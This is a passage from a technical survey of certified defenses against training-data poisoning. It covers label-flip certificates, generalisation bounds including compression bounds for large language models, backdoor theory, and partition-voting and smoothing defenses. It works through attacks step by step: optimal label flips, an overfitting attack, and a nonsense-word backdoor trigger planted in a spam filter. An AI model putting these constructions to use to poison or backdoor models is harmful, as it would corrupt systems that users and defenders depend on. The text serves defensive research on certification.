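Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the calculation fast enough for ordinary image datasets by choosing a very small C. They prove that if C is below a threshold set by the kernel, every coefficient αᵢ equals C for any labels. The prediction is then the sign of Σ yᵢQ(t, xᵢ), a vote in which each training label is weighted by its point's similarity to the test input.

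The optimal attack on a two-class vote is to flip the labels that contribute most to the winning side. If five training points contribute 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1, the total is 9. Flipping the label with the largest contribution reduces the total to 3, and flipping the next makes it −3. The prediction therefore withstands one flip but not two. Sorting the contributions is enough to find how many flips a prediction withstands, and a similar procedure works for more than two classes.

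On CIFAR-10, some correct predictions remain certified up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. In Levine and Feizi's experiments with their voting method, no predictions remained certified beyond 500 flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also split the data among ten infinitely wide networks that vote, and trained them with a squared-error loss instead of the hinge loss. With this ensemble, predictions for half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images withstood at least 219 flips.

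The result covers less of a deep network than the title suggests. For CIFAR-10, the inputs to the certified network are features from SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images. The attacker is assumed to change only labels, so the images and features stay clean. The certified network has one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so it computes a linear function of these features. Training it is very similar to training a linear layer on frozen features. The MNIST version is also shallow, with a single convolutional layer on top of learned features.

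A small C also means that training does very little, because the labels no longer affect the coefficients. Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out that the model is in effect a weighted nearest-neighbour classifier. They report that its accuracy remains competitive but acknowledge a trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

### What the kernel certificate means at finite width

Real networks have layers of finite width. If w is the width of the narrowest layer, the network's output differs from that of the support vector machine by an amount on the order of ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. This expression shrinks slowly, becoming only about 16 times smaller as the width increases from 1,000 to a million. It also leaves out a constant factor, so it does not give a usable margin of error for a particular network.

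Both Sabanayagam and colleagues and Sosnin and colleagues describe the certificate as incomplete, or possibly incomplete, at finite width. This is correct if the defender requires a worst-case score further from zero than the possible difference between the network's output and the support vector machine's. Some stable predictions will miss this margin and go uncertified. Ignoring the difference is worse, because the certificate could then be false for the actual network, making it unsound as well as incomplete. For example, the support vector machine's worst score might be 0.01 while the network's output differs from it by 0.05. Bounding gradient descent directly avoids the infinite-width limit but requires a different kind of proof.

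### Attacks on networks without a certificate

A network without a certificate is not necessarily easy to attack. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* notes that indiscriminate attacks had worked best on convex models and less well on deep networks. Label flipping, for instance, often failed against them.

Attacks are also harder to compute without convexity. To improve a poisoned point, the attacker needs to know how moving it would change the trained weights. The attacker can calculate this exactly from the optimality conditions of a convex model, but has to approximate it for a network, for example by simulating several steps of training after each change. This is slow when the attack needs thousands of points.

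Older attacks avoided this calculation in ways that do not carry over well to deep networks. Koh and colleagues used a decoy, which they usually got by training on many flipped labels. If label flips barely harm a network, this training does not produce a harmful decoy. Another method keeps the network's clean weights fixed and looks for poison whose gradient resembles that of a loss that is lower when the network makes mistakes. It does not account for how the weights change once training on the poison begins.

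The 2022 attack instead trains a second network to generate the poison, so that one update can improve tens of thousands of points together. It also uses second-order information, which accounts for how the victim's weights will respond to a change in the poison. The paper reports that this attack is significantly more effective than earlier ones and at least ten times faster. Some of networks' apparent robustness was therefore due to weak attacks, and a stronger attack might reduce it further.

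Networks with very few labels are easy to damage. Sabanayagam and colleagues show that on a small social network of karate-club members, flipping a single label can reduce a graph network's accuracy by 50%. They also cite an attack in which one flipped label lowered a graph network's accuracy by more than 17% on a reduced version of Cora-ML.

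## From training loss to test loss: concentration, memorisation and hidden triggers

A low loss on the clean training data is useful only if the test loss is low too. In step (i) of their proof, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that a low training loss implies a low test loss, and in an appendix they give a condition that guarantees this for linear classifiers. This step is much harder to prove for neural networks because they can memorise their training data.

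### The size of the concentration term

The guarantee is a *uniform convergence* bound, which limits the difference between training loss and test loss for all permitted models at once. Steinhardt and colleagues take it from Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari (2009). With probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector θ of length at most ρ satisfies

|(1/n) L(θ; D_c) − test loss of θ| ≤ ρR(√(4/n) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))).

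- n is the number of clean points.
- ρ is the greatest length that the defender allows for θ.
- R is the length of the longest input that the source can produce.
- δ is the probability of drawing a clean dataset so unrepresentative that the inequality fails.

The product ρR is the highest score that any permitted classifier can give to any input. The table shows the bound for δ = 0.05 on the four datasets from 2017.

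| Dataset | Clean points | Bound on the difference | ρR at which it reaches 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 0.028 × ρR | 3.5 |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 0.076 × ρR | 1.3 |
| Enron | 4,137 | 0.050 × ρR | 2.0 |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 0.020 × ρR | 4.9 |

The reported certificates leave out the concentration term that separates training loss from test loss. The value of under 0.1 for the two image datasets at ε = 0.3 is U*, which bounds a training loss. With ρR = 10, the concentration term for MNIST-1-7 is 0.28, so the full guarantee would be a test loss of at most about 0.38. Reducing the term to 0.01 at the same ρR would require about 10 million clean images.

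The defender can reduce the term by choosing a smaller ρ, but if ρ is too small, the model cannot reach zero loss on the clean data. Let γ be the distance from the decision boundary to the closest clean point. That point's score has magnitude γ‖θ‖, and its hinge loss is zero only if this magnitude is at least 1. Zero loss on all the clean data therefore requires ρ ≥ 1/γ. If the longest input has length 10 and the closest point is 1 away from the boundary, ρR has to be at least 10.

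The true difference is probably much smaller than the bound, which has to hold for every possible source of inputs no longer than R. The 4% test error measured under the strongest attack in the 2017 image experiments also suggests this, but does not guarantee it.

### Why the bound has to cover every model

The argument would be much simpler for a single classifier chosen before anyone draws the data. With 13,007 clean points, there is at most a 5% chance that its true error exceeds its error on those points by more than 1.1 percentage points. But the attacker sees the clean data first and can look for poison that makes the trained model do well on those points and badly on everything else. Steinhardt and colleagues call this an overfitting attack.

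The attack can succeed even against a linear classifier. Suppose a spam filter of this kind is trained on 1,000 clean e-mails, each with two nonzero features. The first describes the wording and is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The second is 1 and marks the e-mail's unique message ID. The filter ignores IDs that did not occur in training. The attacker adds one e-mail with legitimate wording and no ID, labelled as spam.

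The classifier needs a wording weight of −1 or lower to fit the poisoned e-mail with zero loss. It can still fit all the clean e-mails by giving each spam ID a weight of 2 and each legitimate ID a weight of −2, so that the ID outweighs the wording. The training loss is then zero, but the classifier mislabels every new e-mail.

These weights have a length of about 63. If the defender sets ρ = 64, the attack works, and the bound doesn't rule it out because a difference of 9.2 between training and test loss is allowed. With ρ = 5, the classifier cannot give every ID a large weight. It does better by accepting a loss on the one poisoned e-mail. Its wording weight is then about 0.84, which is enough to classify all new e-mails correctly, and the bound guarantees a test loss of at most about 0.72.

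The uniform bound still applies under attack because it makes no assumption about how θ was chosen and requires only that the clean points be a random sample. The attacker can only influence which θ the defender learns. If the inequality holds for every θ, then no θ has both a low clean training loss and a high test loss.

### Networks that fit random labels

A similar bound for neural networks would require that no permitted network can fit its training data but fail on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary networks can do this. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one of its ten classes and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. The table gives accuracies without regularisation.

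| Network | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three-layer perceptron | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels are unrelated to the images, so test accuracy is no better than guessing. The networks still fit the training set almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks could also fit images made of random pixels.

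Explicit regularisation did not reliably prevent networks from fitting random labels. With a penalty on large weights, Inception and the perceptrons still fit them perfectly on CIFAR-10, though AlexNet no longer did.

Learning theorists measure this flexibility with *Rademacher complexity*, the average agreement between random ±1 labels and the model in a class that fits them best. Uniform bounds grow with this number. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be close to 1, its maximum, for the networks they trained, which would make a bound that covers all such networks useless.

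In another experiment, closer to poisoning, they randomised each label with probability p. The untouched images are still a fair sample of the true source, so the others amount to inserted poison, with ε roughly p/(1 − p). The networks fit the whole training set perfectly at every p, so their loss on the clean part was close to zero, but their test error rose steadily with p, towards 90%. Step (i) therefore fails here even though the labels were corrupted at random, not chosen by an attacker.

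### Only the models that training produces

Most of the networks in such a class are arguably irrelevant, because training on real data never finds them. With clean labels, the networks in the table generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats this as a puzzle, because the learning algorithm generalises well despite having no simple class of models. A bound restricted to the models that training produces might therefore be small.

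*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) narrows the set of models as far as possible, keeping only those that the algorithm outputs on typical datasets. It shows that a uniform bound over this set can still be almost 1, even when every model in it has a tiny test error.

Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal features that reveal the label and D noise features, where D is much larger than the number m of training points. Training starts at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds yx to the weights for each training point. The scores then work out as follows, counted as positive when they point towards the correct label and with D = 1,024m:

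1. On a new point, the signal contributes 4. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the prediction is almost always right.
2. On a training point, the signal also contributes 4. The noise contributes about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that point's own noise.
3. If one reverses the sign of the noise in a training point, its contribution becomes −32. The total is −28, so the prediction is wrong.

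Reversing the noise in the whole training set gives a dataset on which the classifier gets everything wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, this dataset is as likely as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small share of unusual datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every model, and these reversed datasets are not unusual. The bound must therefore allow for an error of nearly 100%, although the classifier's true error is close to zero.

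Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew, up to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, even when the training set had about 60,000 points.

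Both examples show that this kind of proof can fail even when the trained model is good. Neither is an attack, since the classifier never trains on the reversed data. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) makes the related point that uniform convergence may be necessary for a whole class of problems to be learnable and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalises on one source of data.

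Nagarajan and Kolter add that uniform convergence may still work when training includes explicit regularisation, and the 2017 bound relies on a form of this, an explicit limit on the weights. But when they trained deep networks on MNIST, updating on one image at a time, the existing bounds based on the size of the weights grew with the amount of data while the test error fell. By the fitted trend, ten times as much data would reduce the test error by almost two thirds but increase the bounds almost fivefold.

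### Bounds from compression

In the linear example, setting all the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few weights and a useful bound, but the bound does not apply to the original classifier. Other researchers have accepted this limitation and computed bounds for compressed networks.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, start by assigning each possible model h a share P(h) of a total probability of 1, before looking at the data. Models with a short description get a larger share. If the m training documents are independent draws, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

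expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ√((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/(2m)).

Here Δ is the range of the loss. A model that compresses to C bits has a log(1/P(h)) of about 0.69C, so the bound depends on the compressed size instead of the number of weights. The loss is measured in bits per token, as the average of minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token. It has no upper limit, so Lotfi and colleagues mix a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions, which makes Δ finite.

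A bound is *non-vacuous* if it guarantees a lower loss than uniform guessing, which has a loss of 15.6 bits per token for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The 2023 work obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with over 800 million weights, but only by training them in a heavily compressed form that produced ungrammatical text.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token as a data point, although tokens within a document are not independent. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for versions of LLaMA2-70B that store each weight in a few bits. At 2 bits per weight, the model's 70 billion weights take up 140 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square root in the formula is about 0.2. If uniform guessing makes up a tenth of the prediction, Δ is about 18, so the term adds 3.6 bits. If the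 data points were documents of 1,000 tokens each instead, the term would add over 100 bits.

Later bounds remain far above the measured losses. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits for GPT-2 Small, whose measured loss is 7.37 bits. This guarantees little more than narrowing the next token to 29,000 of 50,000 candidates. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and is vacuous. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is non-vacuous at both sample sizes.

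### Whether these bounds survive an attacker

Inserted documents are not independent draws from the true source, so the formula does not apply directly to poisoned data. A defender could sample at random from the collection as received, poison included, but the guarantee would then cover only the average loss on that poisoned collection.

For insertions, step (ii) offers a repair. The n clean documents are still independent draws, and the formula covers all models at once, including the one that the attacker induces. By step (ii), the average loss on the clean documents is at most 1 + ε times the average on everything. Together these give

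expected loss ≤ (1 + ε) × loss on the received data + Δ√((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

This is an inference from the two proofs, not a published theorem. It requires only an assumed ε, without convexity or separate clean data. The adjustment is slight for small budgets. At ε = 0.01, a measured loss of 7.37 bits becomes 7.44.

If the attacker replaces documents instead, the remaining ones are no longer a fair sample, but each replacement can change the average by at most Δ/n. Replacing 1% of the documents therefore adds at most 0.01Δ, or 0.18 bits if Δ is 18 bits.

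The repair also requires that the prior P not depend on the clean sample. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that priors can give tighter bounds if they capture structure specific to the data. The proof no longer holds if a defender derives such a prior from the same sample that appears in the bound, or from a pretrained model that the attacker influenced after seeing that sample.

These bounds can still hold under poisoning, but they guarantee little, because they limit the average loss only to a level close to that of guessing. The token-level bound is narrower still. It covers new continuations of contexts that occurred in training but not new contexts, and a backdoor trigger can be a new context.

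### A backdoor in a linear classifier

If triggered inputs make up a share q of all inputs, a limit of b on the average error only limits the error on those inputs to b/q. With a certified error of 7% and one triggered input in a thousand, b/q is 70, which is no limit because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary data, no limit on the average error, however small, constrains the error on triggered inputs.

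A two-feature spam filter illustrates this. The first feature describes the wording, as before, and is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The second counts how often a particular nonsense word occurs, and is 0 in every clean e-mail. The class means are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The defender uses the oracle filters from the earlier example, with r = 3 and s = 2.

1. The attacker writes e-mails with neutral wording that contain the nonsense word twice, and labels them as legitimate. Each is the point (0, 2) with label −1.
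2. The points pass both filters. They are 2.2 away from the legitimate mean and have a slab score of exactly 2.
3. The weights (1, −0.5) have zero loss on all the clean and poisoned points. Among all weight vectors with zero loss, this one is the shortest, so a very slight penalty on large weights leads the learner to it.
4. On clean e-mails, the second feature is 0 and its weight has no effect. The training loss, the test loss and every prediction on clean mail are the same as without poison.
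5. The attacker now sends spam that contains the nonsense word three times. Its score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so it reaches the inbox.

The loss is convex, training finds the global minimum, and the clean training loss equals the test loss, so every premise of the 2017 bound holds. The bound is correct, but it does not limit this kind of harm.

With a stronger penalty, the attack needs more poisoned e-mails. If the defender adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss, the attack needs ε > λ/6, which is at least 17 poisoned e-mails for λ = 0.01 and 10,000 clean ones. An approved list of words would remove this trigger, but an unused feature is only the simplest case. If two approved words always occur equally often in clean mail, the difference between their counts is always zero, and the attacker can use that difference as the trigger instead.

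### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, some classifier h* in the learner's hypothesis class labels all inputs correctly, and the learner picks a classifier from that class with the fewest training errors. The attacker takes inputs from one class, adds a trigger that does not change their true label, mislabels them and inserts them into the training set.

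For linear classifiers, they show that such an attack exists whenever the clean data leave at least one direction unused. If there are many more features than the data use, the attacker does not have to know which directions are unused, because a random direction will work with high probability.

To cover other kinds of classifier, Manoj and Blum define *memorisation capacity*. A class can memorise k irrelevant sets on top of h* if there are k separate sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning a label to each set, some classifier in the class gives the sets those labels and still agrees with h* on ordinary inputs with probability 1. The memorisation capacity is the largest such k. In the spam example it is at least 1, because a classifier can label spam containing the nonsense word as either spam or legitimate without changing any ordinary prediction.

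For backdoors, the relevant sets consist of triggered inputs. Manoj and Blum prove two main theorems about them:

- If the capacity for such sets is at least 1, a backdoor attack exists. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once.
- If the capacity is 0, no attack can meet their conditions for success.

The capacity depends on the data as well as the class of classifiers. With d features and clean data that occupy only s dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s. For linear classifiers through the origin, the capacity is 0 if clean inputs can occur everywhere in a convex region and no trigger can leave that region. More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even then. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true labels change sign k times along the line, and the learner allows m changes. The capacity is then at least (m − k)/2,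 rounded down, because two extra changes can give a tiny interval the opposite label.

The number of poisoned points in the first theorem does not depend on the amount of clean data, so the fraction of poison that suffices shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. This agrees with the near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed for language models. But the theorem's number is only sufficient, and it can be far more than an attacker needs. It grows with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with more than 5,000 features, as on Enron, the theorem calls for thousands of poisoned e-mails, although 17 were enough in the example above.

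The second theorem offers limited reassurance, because an attack meets Manoj and Blum's conditions only if some classifier fits all the clean and poisoned data without error. Suppose one clean spam e-mail in 100,000 contained the nonsense word three times. The backdoored classifier would misclassify that e-mail, so the attack would no longer meet the conditions, but it would be just as useful to a spammer.

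Limiting the length of the weights can expose some backdoors. Manoj and Blum show that if the clean data have a margin of γ, the trigger moves inputs by at most γ, and the weights have length at most 1/γ, then no classifier can fit a large enough amount of poison with zero margin loss. This loss counts every point that is misclassified or has a score smaller than 1 in magnitude. In the spam example, γ = 1, so the limit is 1, but the backdoored weights have length 1.12. The only weights within the limit that fit the clean data are (1, 0), and their loss on the poison is above zero. The defender can treat a nonzero loss as a sign of poisoning only if clean data would give zero loss, which Enron and IMDB do not.

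A defender who knows the set of possible triggers can train against all of them at once. This either yields a classifier that resists them or leaves a high training loss, in which case the defender can reject the dataset. Manoj and Blum prove this for sufficiently large datasets but note that the computation may be intractable.

They do not calculate the memorisation capacity of a deep network. Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that it is large, since their networks memorised arbitrary labels even for random pixels. This is only indirect evidence, because those networks did not have to classify ordinary images correctly at the same time.

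### Robustness of a single linear prediction

A bound on average loss also gives little protection to one chosen input, even without a trigger. In the label-flipping setting of Gupta and colleagues, the robustness r of a test point is the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the class the attacker wants.

For their lower bound on r, they split the training set into small parts, solve each part exactly as a mixed-integer program and add up the results. The sum is a valid lower bound because a classifier that works for the whole set also works for each part, so it needs at least that part's minimum number of flips. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the desired label, train a classifier and count the original labels it gets wrong. Flipping those labels makes the classifier fit perfectly.

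Some predictions are very fragile. In a dataset of 1,404 handwritten 0s and 4s, flipping two labels was enough for a linear classifier to fit all the training labels and classify a particular 0 as a 4. Two flips are 0.14% of the data and would hardly affect an average.

The lower bounds, which are the actual guarantees, are mostly weak. On 11 of the 15 datasets, the average lower bound was below one flip. On a census dataset with 80,136 training points, the lower bound was zero for most test points but above 500 for 5% of them. The average upper bound on that dataset was 2,542, so the true robustness of most predictions remains unknown.

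A high r does not protect an ordinary support vector machine, because the definition of r requires a classifier that fits every label. Suppose the best linear classifier gets 500 clean training labels wrong. Then r is at least 500 for every test point, including those that the trained model already puts in the class the attacker wants. A lower bound on r is therefore a certificate only for a learner that either fits every training label or returns no classifier. An upper bound on r does not guarantee that an attack using the corresponding label flips will succeed. On the handwritten digits, retraining on the flipped labels produced the desired prediction only 17% of the time on average.

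## Voting and randomisation: guarantees that ignore how the model is trained

A defender can certify individual predictions without analysing the training algorithm. To do this, the defender arranges training so that each data point can affect only a small share of the final decision. A poisoned point can then affect no more than that share, however badly it distorts a network trained on it.

### One vote for each part of the data

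Levine and Feizi do this with many separate models. Their method, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), has three steps:

1. Compute a number from each training point, called its hash, and use it to assign the point to one of S parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by S. With S = 50, an image whose pixels sum to 20,417 goes to part 17.
2. Train one model on each part.
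3. Show a new input to all S models and predict the class with the most votes.

The hash may depend only on the point. If the defender instead assigned points to parts in turn, one inserted point would shift all the later ones into different parts and could affect every model. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the points in each part before training and fix the random seed.

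An attacker who inserts or deletes one point changes one part, and so at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. A lead of at least 2k + 1 votes therefore survives any k insertions or deletions.

Suppose 32 of 50 models vote "spam" and 18 vote "legitimate". After six changes the count is at worst 26 to 24, and the prediction is still spam. A seventh change could tie the vote at 25 to 25, so the vote certifies six changes, or seven if ties go to spam. Each replacement counts as two changes, so six changes amount to only three replacements.

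The attacker knows the hash and can choose which part each poisoned point lands in. The proof allows for this by assuming that every change takes a different vote from the leader. Putting a thousand poisoned points into the same part would take away only one vote.

### Why the proof needs neither convexity nor concentration

The guarantee depends only on vote counts and not on the loss function, so it holds whichever local minimum training reaches, and even if a single poisoned point makes the model trained on its part of the data arbitrarily bad. The 2017 proof needed a concentration bound to extend its guarantee from the clean training data to new inputs. This proof doesn't need that step, because the defender counts the votes on the new input itself.

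The guarantees from voting and randomisation don't depend on how the model is trained, but they are only pointwise. Each certificate shows that one prediction is stable, not that the prediction is correct or that the average loss is low.

Unlike the 2017 bound, this certificate works on the data as received. If the vote lead on that data is large enough to certify six changes, every training set within six changes of the received set gives the same prediction. That includes the unknown clean set if the attacker made at most six changes.

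The certificate also covers backdoors if the trigger would not make a model trained without poison misclassify the input, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. The defender counts the votes on the input with its trigger in place. A large enough lead proves that the clean models would have given the same answer to that input. If they would have misclassified it anyway, the certificate only proves that they would have given the same wrong answer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting to generated text.

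### What voting costs in accuracy

The largest possible radius is about S/2, so a defender who wants large radii needs many parts, which leaves little data to train each model. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images with 43 classes. The median radius is the number of insertions and deletions under which at least half of all test images are still classified correctly.

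| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

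On MNIST, voting works well even when the individual models are weak. With 3,000 parts, a single model is wrong half the time, but its errors are spread over nine other digits, so the right answer usually still gets the most votes. The certificate covers changes to 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, it covers nine changes, or 0.018% of the training set, and the vote is right only 70% of the time. The small Inception network in the memorisation experiments described earlier reached almost 86% when trained on all the data, although the two figures come from different networks.

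More parts can still help against larger attacks. On CIFAR-10, 250 parts certify 34% of test images against 20 changes, while 50 parts certify 19%. With 1,000 parts there is no median radius, because the vote is wrong on more than half the images even without an attack.

Some data do not divide well. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applied plain partitioning to a citation graph, where the links between papers carry much of the information. With more than about 30 parts, the vote did worse than a network that ignores links. If an attacker can alter both labels and links, about ten parts is the practical limit, and the vote then certifies almost nothing against even a single change. In most cases, the paper's own method restores accuracy to between 70% and 80% when there is no attack.

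The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. The images are then trustworthy, so all the models can share features learned from the whole unlabelled collection, and each needs labels only for its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version is 89% accurate and has a median radius of 392 label flips.

On the images of 1s and 7s used in 2017, Levine and Feizi took this to its limit by giving each model a single label. The defender first sorts the images into two clusters without using labels, which separates the digits almost completely. The labels are then needed only to decide which cluster contains the 1s, and each labelled image casts one vote. This classifier is 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction stays the same even if 5,952 of the 13,007 labels are flipped.

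### More from the same votes

DPA's certificate assumes that each poisoned point takes a vote from the leader. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes this worst case milder by letting models share data. The method splits the training set into S × d small parts and trains S × d models, giving each part to d of them. Each model still trains on about 1/S of the data.

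With S = 50 and d = 4, there are 200 models and each point reaches four of them. Suppose three of the four vote for the leading class and one votes for the runner-up. Poisoning that point can switch those three votes to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by six out of 200. Under DPA, switching one vote reduces the lead by two out of 50, equivalent to eight out of 200. To certify k changes, the defender adds up the reductions from the k most damaging parts and checks that the lead is larger than the total.

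Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, found another source of slack. A majority vote ignores how models that voted for neither of the top two classes score those two. Their method adds a second round, in which every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

For example, 20 of 50 models might vote "cat", 15 "dog", 8 "truck" and 7 something else, with ties going against "cat". The lead of five certifies two changes. In the second round, the 15 models that chose neither finalist might split 11 to 4 for "cat", which makes the count 31 to 19. The attacker now has three options:

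- Turning the second round in favour of "dog" takes six changes.
- Knocking "cat" out of the first round also takes six, because both "dog" and "truck" have to catch up with it.
- Getting "truck" into the second round takes four, but it must then beat "cat" as well. If "cat" leads "truck" by 34 to 16 among all the models, that takes nine.

The cheapest option needs six changes, so the run-off certifies five instead of two.

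The next table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that each method certifies as correct, with S = 50. "Boosted" methods train d models on each part, using different random seeds, and average their scores into one vote. Training compute is relative to DPA.

| Method | Training cost | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 1 | 58.1% | 46.4% | 33.5% | 19.4% |
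| Finite Aggregation | 32 | 61.3% | 50.3% | 36.0% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation, run-off | 32 | 62.6% | 52.6% | 38.8% | 22.0% |
| Boosted DPA, run-off | 16 | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |
| Boosted DPA, run-off | 32 | 66.0% | 61.5% | 56.1% | 47.6% |

Rezaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation, but that figure depends on the last row of the table alone. Doubling the training compute from 16 to 32 adds 20 points at an attack size of 20 changes on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB with 50 parts, the same doubling adds less than one point at every attack size they report. The run-off adds at most 3.7 points to boosted DPA on CIFAR-10, so most of the gain comes from the boosting. That experiment would be worth repeating before relying on its result.

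The run-off is still attractive because it needs no extra training. With 250 parts, training DPA with a run-off took about 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with 47 hours for Finite Aggregation at d = 16.

All these percentages assume the attacker can choose different poison for each test image. Wang and colleagues also calculated how far a single poisoned training set could lower accuracy on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, if the attacker can make one change. DPA with 50 parts certifies 67.9% of the images individually, but a single poisoned training set cannot push its accuracy below 68.8%. They give this comparison only for one change because their method for computing the second figure is slow.

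### Counting how hard each vote is to change

In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still described partition voting, including Finite Aggregation and the run-off, as the state of the art against general poisoning. Their improvement applies to label flips. The usual certificate assumes that one flip can change any model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. They calculate how many flips each model can withstand, then look for the fewest flips that would overturn the result.

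Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, with ties going against the leader. An attacker can change the result by turning three votes. The usual certificate assumes that one flip can turn a vote, so it covers two flips. If the leader's three least stable votes take 15, 20 and 30 flips to turn, the attacker needs 65 flips, and the new certificate covers 64.

On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this calculation certified up to 26.5% more flips in the median than 1,000 parts with the usual calculation, so the defender can keep far more data in each part. But the exact counts come from the kernel of an infinitely wide network, so this result does not cover inserted images or networks of ordinary width.

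### Random samples and added noise

Instead of a fixed partition, the defender can train each model on a random sample of the data, a method known as *bagging*. Rose and Oprea trace its poisoning certificate to Jia and colleagues (2021). Suppose an attacker has replaced 20 of 50,000 images and each model trains on 500 images drawn at random, with repeats allowed. The chance that a sample contains no poison is (1 − 20/50,000)^500, or about 82%. At most about 18% of the models can therefore change their vote, so the attacker cannot overturn a lead of more than about 36 percentage points.

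This calculation covers all possible samples, but the defender can train models on only some of them and has to estimate the lead. Rose and Oprea train 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, with a failure probability of 0.001. If each certificate has that chance of being false, about a thousand in every million may be false. DPA has no such error. Wang and colleagues report that DPA certifies over 46% of CIFAR-10 images against ten poisoned points, while random sampling certifies less than 40%. However, the two methods assume slightly different attackers.

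Random samples have an advantage in theory, since several poisoned points can land in the same sample and so affect fewer models. Levine and Feizi calculate that this advantage is small. With 60,000 points, 50 labels per model and 200 flipped labels, random sampling exposes 15.4% of the models to poison, compared with at most 16.7% for a fixed partition.

Another option is *randomised smoothing*, which adds random noise to the training data to limit the effect of a small change. Rosenfeld and colleagues applied it to labels. If the defender flips each label with probability 0.4 before training, a label that was originally "spam" is still "spam" 60% of the time, and one that an attacker has changed to "legitimate" is "spam" 40% of the time. A single altered label can therefore shift the average vote over many noisy training sets by at most 20 percentage points. Rosenfeld and colleagues used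 linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the result of the vote without training thousands of models. On CIFAR-10 their median radius was 175 flips.

Rose and Oprea combine the two approaches. Their training procedure draws a random sample, adds noise to its features and labels, adds noise to the test input, and takes a vote over many repetitions. To certify a prediction against a given threat vector (the four limits introduced earlier), they bound the distance between the probability distributions of the data the models receive with and without the attack. The prediction is safe if no distribution within that distance could overturn the vote.

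The simplest such distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In a variant of the earlier example with 20 altered images, the attacker may move each of those images by an ℓ₂ distance of at most 0.5, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every pixel.

1. A sample contains no altered image with probability 0.82, one with probability 0.16 and two or more with probability 0.02.
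2. With no altered image, the two distributions are identical. With one, their total variation distance is 0.38, and with two it is 0.52.
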